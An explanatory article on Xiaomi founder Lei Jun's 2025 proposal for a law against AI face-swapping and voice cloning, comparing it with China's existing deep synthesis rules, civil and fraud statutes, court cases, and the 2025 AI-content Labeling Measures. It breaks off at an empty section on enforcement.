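# Lei Jun's deepfake proposal and China's deep synthesis and AI labeling rules

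## What did Lei Jun propose in March 2025, and why?

On 4 March 2025 Lei Jun, the founder, chairman and chief executive of the electronics and car maker Xiaomi, publicly asked for stronger law against putting a real person's face or voice into synthetic media ("AI换脸拟声", AI face-swapping and voice imitation). He made the request as a deputy to the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, which holds its full session each March. China had regulated deep synthesis services since January 2023 and public generative AI services since August 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the term in Chinese law for using algorithms such as deep learning to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, and it includes deepfakes. On 14 March 2025, ten days after Lei's request, China published the Labeling Measures, a set of rules on marking AI-generated content.

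### The imitations of his voice

Lei had a personal reason to raise the matter. During the National Day holiday in October 2024, internet users cloned his voice to make clips of him scolding people for bad manners or grumbling about others. *Black Myth! Can You Differentiate Between Real and AI Videos?*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that some joked that AI Lei Jun had sworn at them for the whole holiday. Lei replied in a video that the clips troubled him and asked people to stop, though he still called AI a useful technology. *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (Cao, 2025) quotes him as saying, "I don't think using AI in this way is a good thing."

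On 4 March 2025, as the annual political meetings began in Beijing, Lei put it more strongly. "I am one of the primary victims myself," he said in an interview that appeared in TMTPost's *Xiaomi CEO Calls for Legislation to Tackle AI Face-Swapping and Voice-Cloning Issues* (2025), and urged swift legislation. His written proposal doesn't mention his own case and focuses on more serious harms than prank recordings.

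The deepfake proposal was the last of five suggestions Lei published that day. The other four concerned self-driving cars, the wider business around connected electric vehicles, AI devices, and the green license plates of new energy vehicles, which he thought clashed with car colors. All four are closely related to Xiaomi's products. Deputies keep their ordinary jobs and often make suggestions related to their own businesses. Pekingnology's *"Suggestions" and "Proposals" from Two Sessions* (2021) gives the example of a pig-farming chairman who asked for special financing for large livestock companies. The face-swapping suggestion has a less obvious commercial motive. Lei did not return to it a year later. His five new proposals covered humanoid robots, driving safety, technology for public welfare, talent and industrial tourism, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026).

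### What a deputy's suggestion can do

A single deputy can submit a suggestion (建议) on any area of public work. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Deputies* (2025), which the NPC amended at the same session, sets out the procedure. Staff of the NPC Standing Committee, the smaller body that legislates between the yearly sessions, refer each suggestion to the state body responsible for its subject. That body must study it, consult the deputy and reply within three months of the referral, or within six if the matter is broad or difficult. A deputy dissatisfied with the answer can object. Under the rules of procedure of the National People's Congress (2021), the staff then send the suggestion back to the same body, or to one above it, for a new answer.

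Deputies made 9,160 suggestions at the March 2025 session. Officials distributed them among 211 bodies on 26 March, according to Kong (2026), deputy director of the commission that coordinates the work, in *How are deputies' suggestions handled?*. Replies were therefore due by late June, or by late September for the harder ones. Lei's suggestion touched the internet regulator, the police, banks and telecom operators, so several departments probably had to discuss it before anyone took charge of it. *Lawmakers' thousands of proposals receive responses* (Cao, 2025) reported in November that the 211 bodies had dealt with all 9,160 on schedule. This official figure counts replies, which can include polite refusals. Ministries post many of their replies online, but individual replies are hard to trace because some omit the deputy's name and Pekingnology knew of no central collection.

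The Chinese title of Lei's document calls it a suggestion (建议), but some English-language coverage blurred this. Global Times' *NPC deputies, CPPCC members call for stronger governance on AI deepfakes* (2025), for instance, describes it as a "motion", a word that usually translates 议案, a bill. A bill from deputies needs the backing of a whole delegation or at least 30 deputies and calls on the legislature itself to act, whereas most suggestions go to an administrative agency, as Changhao (2025) explains in *May 2025*, an issue of the newsletter NPC Observer Monthly. Deputies introduced only 269 bills in 2025. Even if the Presidium, which runs the session, keeps such a bill off the agenda, a special committee must consider it and report to the Standing Committee. A suggestion carries no such right, and the agencies that receive most suggestions cannot pass the new statute Lei was asking for.

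Agencies can also influence what deputies propose. Changhao writes that before each session, the Standing Committee arranges for agencies to brief deputies on current policies and work priorities and to recommend topics for future proposals, to make those proposals "more targeted and feasible". Kong describes similar briefings. A deputy may therefore ask for something because an agency is already working on it, so a later rule's resemblance to a suggestion is weak evidence that the suggestion led to the rule. No public source shows whether Lei received such a briefing.

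### Why the rank of a law matters

Lei's main complaint was about legal rank. Among national laws and rules, statutes passed by the NPC or its Standing Committee rank highest after the constitution. Next come the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, and then the departmental rules of ministries and other central agencies. The Legislation Law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国立法法* (2023), governs how the state makes all three, as well as local regulations and rules. Agencies also issue many notices and other guidance, which rank below rules and are not in that law's opening list.

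An agency's rule can do less than a statute. The State Council's 2017 decision on how agencies make rules, *国务院关于修改《规章制定程序条例》的决定*, bars departmental rules from cutting citizens' rights or adding to their duties without a basis in a statute or an act of the State Council. It also bars agencies from using their own rules to enlarge their powers. Under the Meizhou Municipal Government's *新行政处罚法理解与适用工作指引*, a guide for officials to the revised Administrative Penalty Law, agencies must stop imposing any penalty that has no basis in a law, regulation or rule, so a notice is not enough. Local government rules can create only warnings, public criticism and fines up to a set amount, and the penalty law limits departmental rules to much the same penalties. Only a statute can create a crime or set its punishment.

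The 2023 rule on deep synthesis shows what Lei had in mind. The *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), or Deep Synthesis Provisions, is a departmental rule that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content, issued jointly with the industry ministry and the police ministry. Article 1 cites the statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information as its basis. Article 3 gives the CAC overall coordination and leaves the telecom and police authorities to supervise "according to their respective duties", without specifying how those duties are divided. No statute devoted to AI ranked above the rule in March 2025. China still had no such statute in January 2026, as two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 贾 and 龙 (2026), pointed out in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a comment on a later set of draft rules. They added that regulators had to rely on general laws instead.

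### The text of the proposal

Xiaomi's official account released the suggestions on 4 March, and Laoyaoba (2025), a Chinese technology news site, carried the full text. The fifth suggestion is titled, in rough translation, "Suggestion on strengthening governance of 'AI face-swapping and voice imitation', a disaster area of illegal infringement".

Lei first praised the splendid progress of China's AI industry and noted that face-swapping and voice imitation had become popular uses of the technology in film, advertising and social media. He objected to its "improper abuse", which led to violations of people's rights over their likeness and personal information, fraud, and reputational damage so extensive that it can be nearly impossible to repair. He wrote that the problem is hard to govern because the raw material is easy to get, the tools take little skill, and the people who misuse them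 are good at hiding.

Lei made three groups of requests, the most ambitious of which concerned legislation. He acknowledged that China already had the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Interim Measures, the 2023 rule on generative AI services, and that a draft of the Labeling Measures had finished public consultation. He called all this useful exploration, but argued that the provisions on face-swapping and voice imitation had too low a legal rank, were general, and were scattered across several documents. He also said that the duties of the various departments overlapped or needed clarifying. As a result, victims could rely only on scattered articles in basic laws about privacy, likeness and reputation.

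Victims of voice cloning had a remedy under general law, at least when they could find the companies responsible, so that last step is too strong if it means they had no real remedy. In April 2024, Cao reports, the Beijing Internet Court held that two companies had infringed a voice-over artist's rights under the Civil Code. A media company had passed her recordings to a software developer, which used AI to copy her voice. The copy matched her vocal characteristics, intonation and pronunciation so closely that the court treated it as her voice. General law would have helped Lei less, because he faced anonymous users posting joke recordings over a holiday.

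Lei proposed a single-issue law (单行法), which would cover one defined problem rather than AI as a whole. Xu (2025), in *Xiaomi's CEO Suggests More Innovation, Better Regulation of AI, Self-Driving Cars*, translated the term as "unilateral law", which loses this meaning. Lei wanted China to "explore" such a law for a representative problem like face-swapping and voice imitation, and to raise its legal rank while giving security and development equal weight. The law would sort uses by type and level of risk, set firm limits on what people may do with the technology, improve the rules of evidence in infringement cases, and increase penalties for crimes committed with AI. He also asked for detailed supervision of new issues and a shared set of AI ethics.

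Lei's proposal therefore needed a higher-ranking law for practical reasons as well as for standing. A departmental rule issued by the CAC cannot increase criminal penalties or change the rules of evidence for the courts. But Lei did not say where the red lines should be (for instance, whether parody of a public figure would be lawful, or whether consent should decide everything), who should have to prove what, or which offenses deserved longer sentences. Suggestions are normally this brief, but the lack of detail makes it hard to judge later whether a given law meets his request.

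Lei's second group of requests concerned the companies and people a fake passes through, which he listed as software providers, content makers, online platforms, users who share material, financial firms and telecom operators. He wanted them to achieve "prevention beforehand, blocking midway and punishment afterward". Platforms should get support to develop tools that can accurately identify synthetic content, and should put more staff and money into this work. Messaging software and content platforms should improve their patrols, review, complaint channels and emergency procedures so that they cut off harmful material in time. He also proposed industry pacts, awards for platforms that do well, and cooperation across borders.

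Most of the verbs in this part of the proposal are "support" and "encourage", though its heading, about making every party carry its responsibilities and obligations, sounds stern. Lei named no penalty for a platform that fails to detect a fake. He included banks and telecom operators in the chain, presumably because fraud needs a payment and often a phone line, but assigned them no specific task. The list doesn't name makers of phones and other devices, such as Xiaomi, though it ends with "and so on".

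Lei's remaining requests were for public education. He said the main targets of traps that use fake faces and voices were young people, who are curious about new technology, and old people, who often lack digital skills. He wanted schools to add ethics to the AI textbooks used by primary and secondary pupils, and he called for outreach to older people. He also wanted the wider public to learn to guard their faces, voices and fingerprints, report infringing content through official channels, and spot the flaws in fakes. These lessons would appear on the social media and short-video platforms where the fakes circulate.

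Labels are absent from all of these requests. They come up once, in the passing reference to the draft whose consultation had ended.

### What others asked for at the same sessions

Others also raised the issue. Fu, reporting for the Finance Associated Press on 4 March, counted nearly ten deputies and political advisers with suggestions on AI fakery, fraud and infringement.

Li Dongsheng, chairman of the electronics maker TCL and also an NPC deputy, did ask for labels. *TCL, Midea Executives Propose Stricter AI Rules to Combat Deepfakes* (Wang, 2025) reports that he wanted China to quickly introduce labeling rules for AI-generated content, with clear penalties for AI service providers that don't comply and defined responsibilities for platforms and users. His request, as summarized in Science and Technology Daily's *两会代表委员共话科普新愿景* (2025), would require companies that provide deep synthesis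 to label what their systems generate, and require users to label synthetic video or audio when they post it.

Zhong Zheng, another deputy and a vice president of the appliance maker Midea, was worried about consumer fraud, in which fake videos of celebrities and experts promote products and cost buyers, especially elderly ones, a lot of money. Wang reports that she proposed stricter audits of AI-generated videos and mandatory warning labels.

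Like Lei, the actor Jin Dong had been imitated with AI, and swindlers used the fake videos to cheat his fans. Sixth Tone's *Two Sessions* reports that he called for stricter regulation, and Lu's *Chinese actor expresses concern over AI scams impersonating him, seeks tougher laws* reports that he called for legislation. Jin is a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets alongside the NPC and cannot legislate. A single member can submit a "proposal" (提案), and most proposals go to ministries for a reply, much as deputies' suggestions do.

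## What did the 2023 rules already cover, and what did he want beyond them?

When Lei made his proposal, two departmental rules already regulated in some detail the companies that offer face-swapping and voice imitation. They placed far fewer duties on the people who use such services, and neither gave victims a right to sue. Several statutes gave victims that right or punished the worst uses, so his complaint that the law was weak is justified for some of his requests and overstated for others.

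### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

The Deep Synthesis Provisions assign duties by role, and most of them fall on the provider. Under Article 23, a provider offers the service, a technical supporter supplies technology for it, and a user makes or spreads material with it. If someone clones Lei's voice in an app, the company running the app is the provider, a firm that licenses the voice model to that company is probably a technical supporter, and the person who types the script is the user.

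Article 6 bars every organization and individual from using deep synthesis services to make or spread information that statutes or State Council regulations prohibit, or for activities they prohibit, such as infringing other people's lawful rights. This covers a face swap that violates someone's rights over their likeness, but only because another law makes it unlawful. The article separately bars providers and users from making or spreading false news.

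Lei had complained that abusers hide well. Article 9 partly addresses this by requiring providers to verify each user's real identity, for instance through a mobile number or identity card, and to block unverified users from publishing. But the provider holds the name, so a victim still needs the provider, the police or a court to release it. Article 2 also limits the rule to internet services, so someone who runs voice-cloning software on a home computer may have no provider to check their identity.

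Providers must also review users' inputs and the resulting outputs, using software or staff. Under Article 10, they must keep a library of features for recognizing illegal and harmful material, and when they find such material they must deal with it, keep records and report it. They can restrict or close the user's account. Articles 11 and 12 also require providers to rebut false information and run a complaints channel with published response times. Article 13 requires app stores to check that deep synthesis apps have completed the required safety assessments and filings.

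Article 14 is the provision closest to Lei's concern. It requires providers and technical supporters that offer face or voice editing to prompt users to inform the person being edited and get that person's "separate consent", meaning consent to this particular use. The company doesn't have to check for consent or stop a user who has none, so a prankster could presumably ignore the prompt and clone Lei's voice.

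Article 15 requires companies that supply models or templates for generating or editing faces and voices to carry out a security assessment or hire a specialist body to do it.

The rule also required labels two years before Lei's proposal, which may be why he didn't ask for them. Article 16 requires providers to keep logs and to put a technical mark on everything their services generate or edit. The mark must not interfere with use. Article 17 also requires a prominent label where the result could confuse or mislead the public. The cases it lists include voice imitation, face generation, face replacement and the manipulation of faces or posture. Article 18 forbids anyone to use technical means to delete, alter or hide the mark or the label.

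Article 19 requires services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilize society to file their algorithms. Article 20 requires a security assessment when such a provider launches a new product of that kind. These duties concern influence over the public at large and give little direct help to a person who has been imitated.

Penalties are the least developed part of the 2023 rules. Under Article 21, regulators who find a major information security risk can order a company to suspend updates or new registrations. Article 22 sets no fine of its own. It refers breaches by providers and technical supporters to other laws and regulations but does not cover users, so a user who ignores the consent prompt faces punishment only if the conduct breaks some other law.

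### The Interim Measures

The CAC issued the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), or Interim Measures, with the agreement of six other agencies. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, so the Measures would not cover a film studio with a face-swapping tool for its own editors.

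Article 4 bars providers and users from infringing other people's rights to their likeness, reputation, honor, privacy or personal information. The list omits voice, although the same clause also requires respect for others' lawful rights in general. Article 7 requires companies that train models on personal information to have the person's consent or another legal basis.

The Interim Measures make providers more responsible for output than the earlier rule did. Article 9 gives them the responsibilities of a producer of online content and, where personal data is involved, those of a personal information processor. A company whose model generates a fake at a user's request would therefore find it hard to argue that it only supplied a neutral tool. Article 12 requires providers to label images, videos and other output in accordance with the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and adds no labeling format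 of its own.

Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through steps such as training the model further, and report to the authorities. The provider must also act against users who break the law with its service. Article 15 requires a complaints system, and Article 17 repeats the filing and assessment duties for services that can influence public opinion.

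All this applies to the company that generates the fake. Neither 2023 rule obliges a video platform or messaging service to search for fakes that users made elsewhere. Lei asked for better detection and faster blocking on platforms to address that gap.

The Interim Measures also support his complaint about overlapping departments. Article 16 lists eight kinds of department, from the internet regulator to the press authorities, and leaves each to supervise according to its duties. But his request to sort uses by type and risk was already official policy. Article 3 adopts regulation by category and level, and Article 16 directs agencies to write rules or guidance to match. He was in effect asking regulators to apply this principle to faces and voices.

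### What low rank means for penalties

Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) lets a departmental rule spell out penalties that a statute or State Council regulation already provides, within the limits set there. If neither provides penalties, the heaviest one the rule can create is a fine, up to a ceiling the State Council sets.

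The State Council set that ceiling in November 2021 in *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知*, a notice on applying the Administrative Penalty Law. The normal maximum is 100,000 yuan, or roughly $14,000. It rises to 200,000 yuan if a violation affects life, health or financial security and has harmful results. A department needs the State Council's approval to set a higher fine, which may not exceed what statutes or regulations set for similar conduct.

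So if no statute required voice-cloning apps to include the consent prompt, the CAC could normally fine them no more than 100,000 yuan for leaving it out, which would be a small sum for a large company. Under the notice, such fines are also a stopgap. Once a rule has been in force for a while, a department that needs to keep its fine and give it a higher legal basis should ask the State Council to start that process. This is close to Lei's argument for raising the rules' rank.

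Rank is only part of the explanation, though, because the 2023 rules could have set fines up to the ceiling for duties that no statute covered, and they set none. Where the statutes have gaps, Article 21 of the Interim Measures provides for warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the problem, then suspension of the service if the case is serious or the provider refuses to comply.

A statute would remove a separate legal doubt about the power to suspend. The penalty law counts an order to suspend business as a penalty, and Article 13 doesn't include it among those a departmental rule can create. The CAC may regard suspending a service as a corrective measure instead, but the State Council warns agencies in its notice not to impose penalties under another name.

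### The statutes that already applied

Lei wrote that victims could rely only on scattered articles about privacy, likeness and reputation, but those articles were more specific than his description suggests. Article 1019 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) forbids infringing a person's likeness by "falsifying other's image by utilizing information technology", which describes a deepfake fairly well. It also bars making, using or publishing someone's image without consent unless the law provides otherwise. Article 1023 applies the likeness rules to voices, adapted as needed, and Article 1024 protects reputation.

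The code also offers a faster remedy than damages. Under Article 997, a person with evidence that someone is violating these rights, or is about to, can ask a court to order them to stop if delay would cause irreparable harm. Article 995 removes the time limit on claims for an apology or an end to the infringement.

Article 1036 protects people who reasonably process information that someone has disclosed, unless that person expressly refuses. Lei's voice was already public from years of product launches, but his public request in October 2024 that people stop using it would probably count as a refusal.

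Victims can also bring claims against companies under data protection law. The National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) treats biometric data as sensitive and requires separate consent to process it. The consent in Article 14 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions therefore has a basis in statute, although the requirement to prompt users to obtain it does not. Companies can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's revenue for serious violations. In a claim for damages, Article 69 of the law requires the company to prove that it was not at fault, which is already the kind of evidence rule favoring victims that Lei requested.

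Fraud could already bring a life sentence under Article 266 of the Criminal Law, according to Global Law Experts, a legal directory. Heavier punishment for AI fraud could therefore only mean longer sentences in less serious cases. There is more room to raise the penalty for defamation, which carries at most three years in prison.

The statute that overlaps most with Lei's proposal is the National People's Congress' *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022). It never mentions AI, but it applies to any fraud that criminals commit remotely through telecom or network technology, including a call in a cloned voice. Suppose a swindler imitates a grandson and asks an elderly woman to transfer money. The law puts duties on companies at several points:

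- Telecom operators must block and trace calls from spoofed numbers (Article 13) and recheck the identity behind suspicious phone cards (Article 11).
- Banks and payment firms must monitor accounts for suspicious transactions and take precautions, which can include delaying a payment (Article 18). They must also cooperate when the police order an urgent stop or freeze (Article 20).
- Internet companies must recheck suspicious accounts and restrict or suspend them where the rules require (Article 22).

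Article 6 divides responsibility more clearly than either 2023 rule, putting the police in charge and making the financial, telecom and internet regulators responsible for their own industries. Article 8 requires anti-fraud education that pays special attention to the old and the young, the same groups Lei singled out. Fines under the law's sixth chapter reach 5 million yuan for telecom operators, banks and internet companies, 50 times the normal ceiling for a departmental rule. Regulators can also fine the managers responsible up to 200,000 yuan each.

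Banks and telecom operators already had detailed duties when Lei put them on his list. But the fraud law does not help when a fake humiliates someone without taking money, as the clips of Lei did.

The telecom fraud law is a precedent for the single-issue law Lei wanted. Li Ning, a deputy director of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, presented the draft in October 2021 and argued that existing provisions were rather scattered and that some policy documents needed to become law. Lei made much the same case about deepfakes. The Standing Committee passed the fraud law less than eleven months later. But Li could also describe telecom fraud as the crime with the most cases and the largest losses, and cite repeated instructions from Xi Jinping, while Lei had no comparable figures or political backing.

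### What courts had done with the general law

A voice-over artist's April 2024 case is the best evidence that courts could act without a new statute. The artist, surnamed Yin, had found an AI copy of her voice in online audiobooks and traced it to a text-to-speech product. A media company owned the copyright in her recordings, and a software firm needed only one of them to build the product, which other companies then resold or put into an app.

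The Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of its AI cases, includes a ruling that copyright in a recording doesn't include the right to license an AI copy of the speaker's voice. The court also held that the law protects a synthetic voice only if the general public, or people in the relevant field, can connect it to a particular person from its timbre, intonation and manner of speaking. The clips of Lei would probably meet this test easily, since the joke depended on listeners recognizing him.

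Yin had asked for 600,000 yuan. The court ordered the media company and the software firm to pay 250,000, and the software firm and the app company to apologize. The app company owed no damages because it had bought the product at a reasonable price and didn't know that Yin hadn't consented. Nobody appealed. A case summary from WIPO, the World Intellectual Property Organization, lists four articles of the Civil Code as the relevant law but neither of the 2023 rules.

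Even a victim who can identify the companies responsible, as Yin could, has to wait for a remedy. Cao (2024) reported in *AI-generated voice mimicry infringes on rights* that Yin had sued in 2023. A deepfake made as a holiday joke spreads long before a judgment like hers arrives.

Damages can also be too small to deter a profitable app. In May 2023 a court in Chongqing found that a face-swapping app had violated the rights of a man surnamed Peng by offering his image to paying members. He had claimed more than 50,000 yuan, but according to a second WIPO summary, the court awarded him 3,000 yuan and an apology.

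Another case in the Beijing court's collection supports Lei's point that the law is scattered. A company took videos by a blogger surnamed Liao, replaced Liao's face with other people's, and sold the results as face-swapping templates. The court found no violation of Liao's right to likeness, because viewers would not recognize Liao from the makeup, costumes and camera work that remained. But it found that the company had violated Liao's personal information rights by processing the original face without consent. Liao won an apology and compensation, even though the likeness claim, which a layperson would try first, had failed. A single statute on face-swapping could at least address likeness and personal information together.

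### Where the red lines would go

Lei did not say where his "red lines" should be, though existing law already suggested several options. If the test is consent, as in Article 1019 of the Civil Code, every unauthorized clip of him is unlawful, even an obvious joke, because the code's exceptions cover uses such as news reporting, teaching and research but not parody. If the test is confusion, as in Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, a prominent label might be enough. A test of harm to reputation would probably allow a clip in which he scolds people for bad manners but prohibit one in which he swears at customers.

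Article 998 of the Civil Code directs judges to consider the occupations of both sides, the reach of the act, its purpose and the degree of fault. A firm rule would make outcomes easier to predict but would leave judges less discretion, and a famous executive might prefer a stricter rule than the people who joke about him. Lei's request for better evidence rules is equally open to interpretation. It could mean a lighter burden of proof for victims, longer storage of the logs that providers already keep, or official methods for testing whether a clip is fake.

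The table compares his main requests with the law in force on 4 March 2025.

| Lei's request | Status | Law at the time |
|---|---|---|
| A single-issue law on face-swapping and voice imitation | New | Two departmental rules and several general statutes |
| Sorting uses by type and risk | Partly covered | A principle in the Interim Measures, with extra duties for face and voice tools |
| Red lines for use | Partly covered | Consent rules in the Civil Code, but no specific rule on parody |
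| Better evidence rules | Partly covered | Companies must disprove fault in data protection claims |
| Heavier punishment for crimes committed with AI | New | Ordinary offenses applied, with no general increase for using AI |
| Clearer division of work among departments | Partly covered | Clear for fraud, vague in the 2023 rules |
| Detection and rapid blocking by platforms | Partly covered | Duties on services that generate fakes, and on internet companies in fraud cases |
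| A role for banks and telecom operators | Already covered for fraud | Detailed duties and large fines in the fraud law |
| Industry self-regulation | Already covered | Article 5 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions encourages it |
| Education for young and old people | Partly covered | Required for fraud, but not for AI ethics in textbooks |

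## What do the 2025 Labeling Measures require, and were they a response to him?

Regulators had drafted the Labeling Measures and settled their technical design before Lei spoke, so the Measures were not a response to him. They turn the marking duties in Articles 16 and 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions into detailed instructions for companies that generate synthetic content. They also add duties for the platforms that carry it, the app stores that distribute the tools and the people who post the results. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them jointly with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. The text, titled *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in one English translation, has only 14 articles. Most of the technical detail is in a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, which took effect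 with the Measures on 1 September 2025.

### Labels that people can see or hear

Article 4 requires a visible label on the output of services that could confuse or mislead the public, including face replacement and voice imitation. An annex to the standard adds other typical cases, such as pictures and videos made from text prompts, so few public AI generators are likely to be exempt. A text label must mention AI and state that the content is generated or synthetic, so "AI生成" (AI-generated) is enough.

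| Medium | Form of the label | Position | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small mark containing "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Legible type and color |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Height of 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | A spoken notice or a rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frames | Height of 5% of the shortest side, for two seconds |
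| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame | Height of 5% of the shortest side |

In a 1080p video, the label text must be at least 54 pixels tall. The audio rhythm is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Few listeners will recognize it, so a spoken notice would do more to warn someone targeted with a cloned voice.

For text and audio, a provider can show a notice in the app's interface instead of marking the content. But when users download, copy or export content, Article 4 requires the file to contain a visible label. Labels in the middle or at the end of a video are optional, so someone who trims the opening seconds may remove the only label.

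### Labels inside the file

Article 5 requires providers to put an embedded label in the metadata of each generated file, meaning the descriptive data stored alongside the picture or sound. The standard sets out a field named "AIGC" with seven entries:

- "Label" is 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, and 3 if someone suspects that it is.
- "ContentProducer" and "ProduceID" hold the name or code of the company that generated the content and its unique number for the item.
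- "ContentPropagator" and "PropagateID" hold the same details for the platform that spreads it. The generating company first fills these with its own details.
- "ReservedCode1" and "ReservedCode2" leave room for security information, such as a digital signature that would reveal tampering.

A file may carry only one such label. The label identifies companies, not the user, but the company can match the item number to an account if it has kept its records.

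The Measures encourage but don't require digital watermarks, which alter the content itself and can therefore survive some kinds of copying. In a question-and-answer notice published with the Measures, a CAC official explained that watermarks in multimedia files and embedded labels in text were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. Leaving watermarks optional made compliance cheaper, but it also made labels easier to remove.

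### What platforms, app stores and users must do

Article 6 contains the largest change from the 2023 rules, because it applies to platforms that had no part in making the fake. A platform must check the metadata of uploads and put a prominent notice beside synthetic content. The wording depends on the evidence:

1. If the metadata identify the content as AI-generated, the notice states this as a fact.
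2. If the platform finds no embedded label but the user declares the content synthetic, the notice states that it may be.
3. If there is no embedded label or declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice describes the content as suspected.

The platform then writes its own name and item number into the metadata, along with the matching value of "Label". The notice is more tentative when it relies on a user's declaration than when it relies on intact metadata, presumably because the platform can't verify the declaration. Article 6 sets no minimum accuracy for detection and doesn't expressly require platforms to run a detector on every upload.

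Article 7 requires app stores to ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and, if it does, to check their labeling materials. Xiaomi runs an app store, so the Measures apply to it. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) lists Xiaomi among the phone makers that had tightened their vetting of developers and rechecked apps already on sale. Huawei went further and added a dedicated review of labels to its store, according to a CAC notice of July 2026.

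Article 9 lets a user ask for a file without a visible label, which a film studio or advertising agency might need. The provider must first set out the user's labeling duties in an agreement, and must keep logs, including who received the file, for at least six months. The file must still carry the embedded label. A user who later publishes the file must declare it and add a visible label.

Article 10 requires anyone who posts synthetic content to declare it and use the platform's labeling function. It also forbids maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, or supplying tools or services for doing so. The Deep Synthesis Provisions already banned removing labels by technical means, but the bans on forging labels and supplying such tools are new. A forged "AI-generated" label could discredit a genuine recording.

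### A face-swapped advertisement

Suppose a seller of herbal tea uses an online tool to put a famous actor's face and voice into an advertisement. This example is realistic, since the CAC's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026) lists accounts on several platforms that imitated celebrities to sell goods.

The tool must first prompt the seller to get the actor's consent, as the Deep Synthesis Provisions require. It then puts "AI生成" in a corner of the opening frames. In the file's metadata, it sets "Label" to 1 and records its own name and an item number. The downloaded file carries both labels. If the seller asks for a copy without the visible label under Article 9, the metadata label stays, and the tool's operator keeps a log of the request.

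If the seller uploads the file unchanged, the video platform reads the metadata, displays a notice that the advertisement is AI-generated, and adds its own name and number to the file. An investigator who later obtains a copy can contact the tool's operator, which should know who the seller is from its registration checks.

Suppose the seller plays the video on a screen, records it, and crops out the corner with the visible label. The new file has the same pictures and sound but none of the original metadata. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels, notes that a screenshot is also enough to remove the information stored under C2PA, an international metadata standard. The seller has no reason to declare the fake, so any new label depends on the platform's detector. If the detector finds traces of AI, viewers see a notice that the video is suspected to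 be synthetic; otherwise they see no notice. Either way, the platform can't restore the name of the tool, and an investigator has to start from the seller's account.

The seller has broken Article 10 by hiding the labels and failing to declare. But the actor has a complaint even in the first version, where every label is in place, because labeling the endorsement as synthetic doesn't mean the actor consented to it. Labeling the joke clips of Lei would not have meant that he consented either, and most listeners already knew they were fake.

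### Whether Lei influenced the Measures

The dates leave almost no room for it.

- September 2024: the CAC publishes a draft of the Measures for comment.
- 28 February 2025: the national standards authorities issue GB 45438-2025.
- 4 March: Lei publishes his proposal.
- 7 March: the four agencies date the final Measures.
- 14 March: the CAC publishes them.
- 26 March: officials distribute the deputies' suggestions to the bodies that must reply.

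Even the prank recordings of October 2024 came after the draft. The standard is particularly strong evidence because its introduction cites the Measures by name, and its three values for "Label" match the three levels of certainty in Article 6. The main design was therefore fixed at least four days before Lei spoke. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) likewise describes the Measures and the standard as carrying out duties set by earlier regulations. This history is easy to miss in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It gives 7 March 2025 as the date of both proposal and enactment, which makes the Measures look as if they were written in three days.

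In its announcement, the CAC presented the Measures as the agencies' response to widespread public calls for faster special legislation, stronger technical supervision and firmer responsibility for platforms. These demands sound much like Lei's proposal, but the CAC named nobody, and many people had made such calls. Li Dongsheng of TCL had asked for labeling rules outright, though as late as Lei made his proposal. The CAC official said the drafting involved research, broad consultation and several rounds of technical trials.

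No public evidence suggests that anyone changed the Measures between 4 and 7 March in response to Lei, though someone could have changed a sentence. The text of his proposal contains no request about labels that a drafter could have adopted. At most, he was a famous supporter of a demand that the CAC was already preparing to cite.

### How far the Measures serve his aims

Lei had complained that the rules on face-swapping ranked too low, and the Labeling Measures rank lower still. The agencies issued them as a notice. In the question-and-answer notice, the CAC official said they were a "normative document" (规范性文件), a category below departmental rules, and that they refine existing requirements. Article 1 lists the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Interim Measures among their legal bases. The CAC cited a demand for special legislation, but the Measures it issued in response are not legislation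 in the formal sense.

The Measures' low legal rank explains why they contain no penalties of their own. Article 13 leaves violations to the internet, telecom, police and broadcasting authorities, acting under other laws and rules. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of laws on misinformation, also notes that sanctions may come from elsewhere. A generator that omits labels also breaches the Deep Synthesis Provisions, so regulators can cite those. They have less to rely on when a platform fails to check metadata, because neither 2023 rule contained that duty, and the same is probably true of the Measures' other new obligations.

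The Measures address Lei's requests about platforms more than his other requests. They give video and messaging services a defined task and a reason to invest in detection, since these services have little else to rely on when a file lacks metadata. The embedded label could also help a victim prove where a fake came from, though it doesn't change the burden of proof in court. The Measures contain nothing on heavier punishment, limits on parody or the role of banks. Under Article 13, the four authorities each act "according to their duties", the same loose division of labor that Lei had criticized.

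### Enforcement since September 2025

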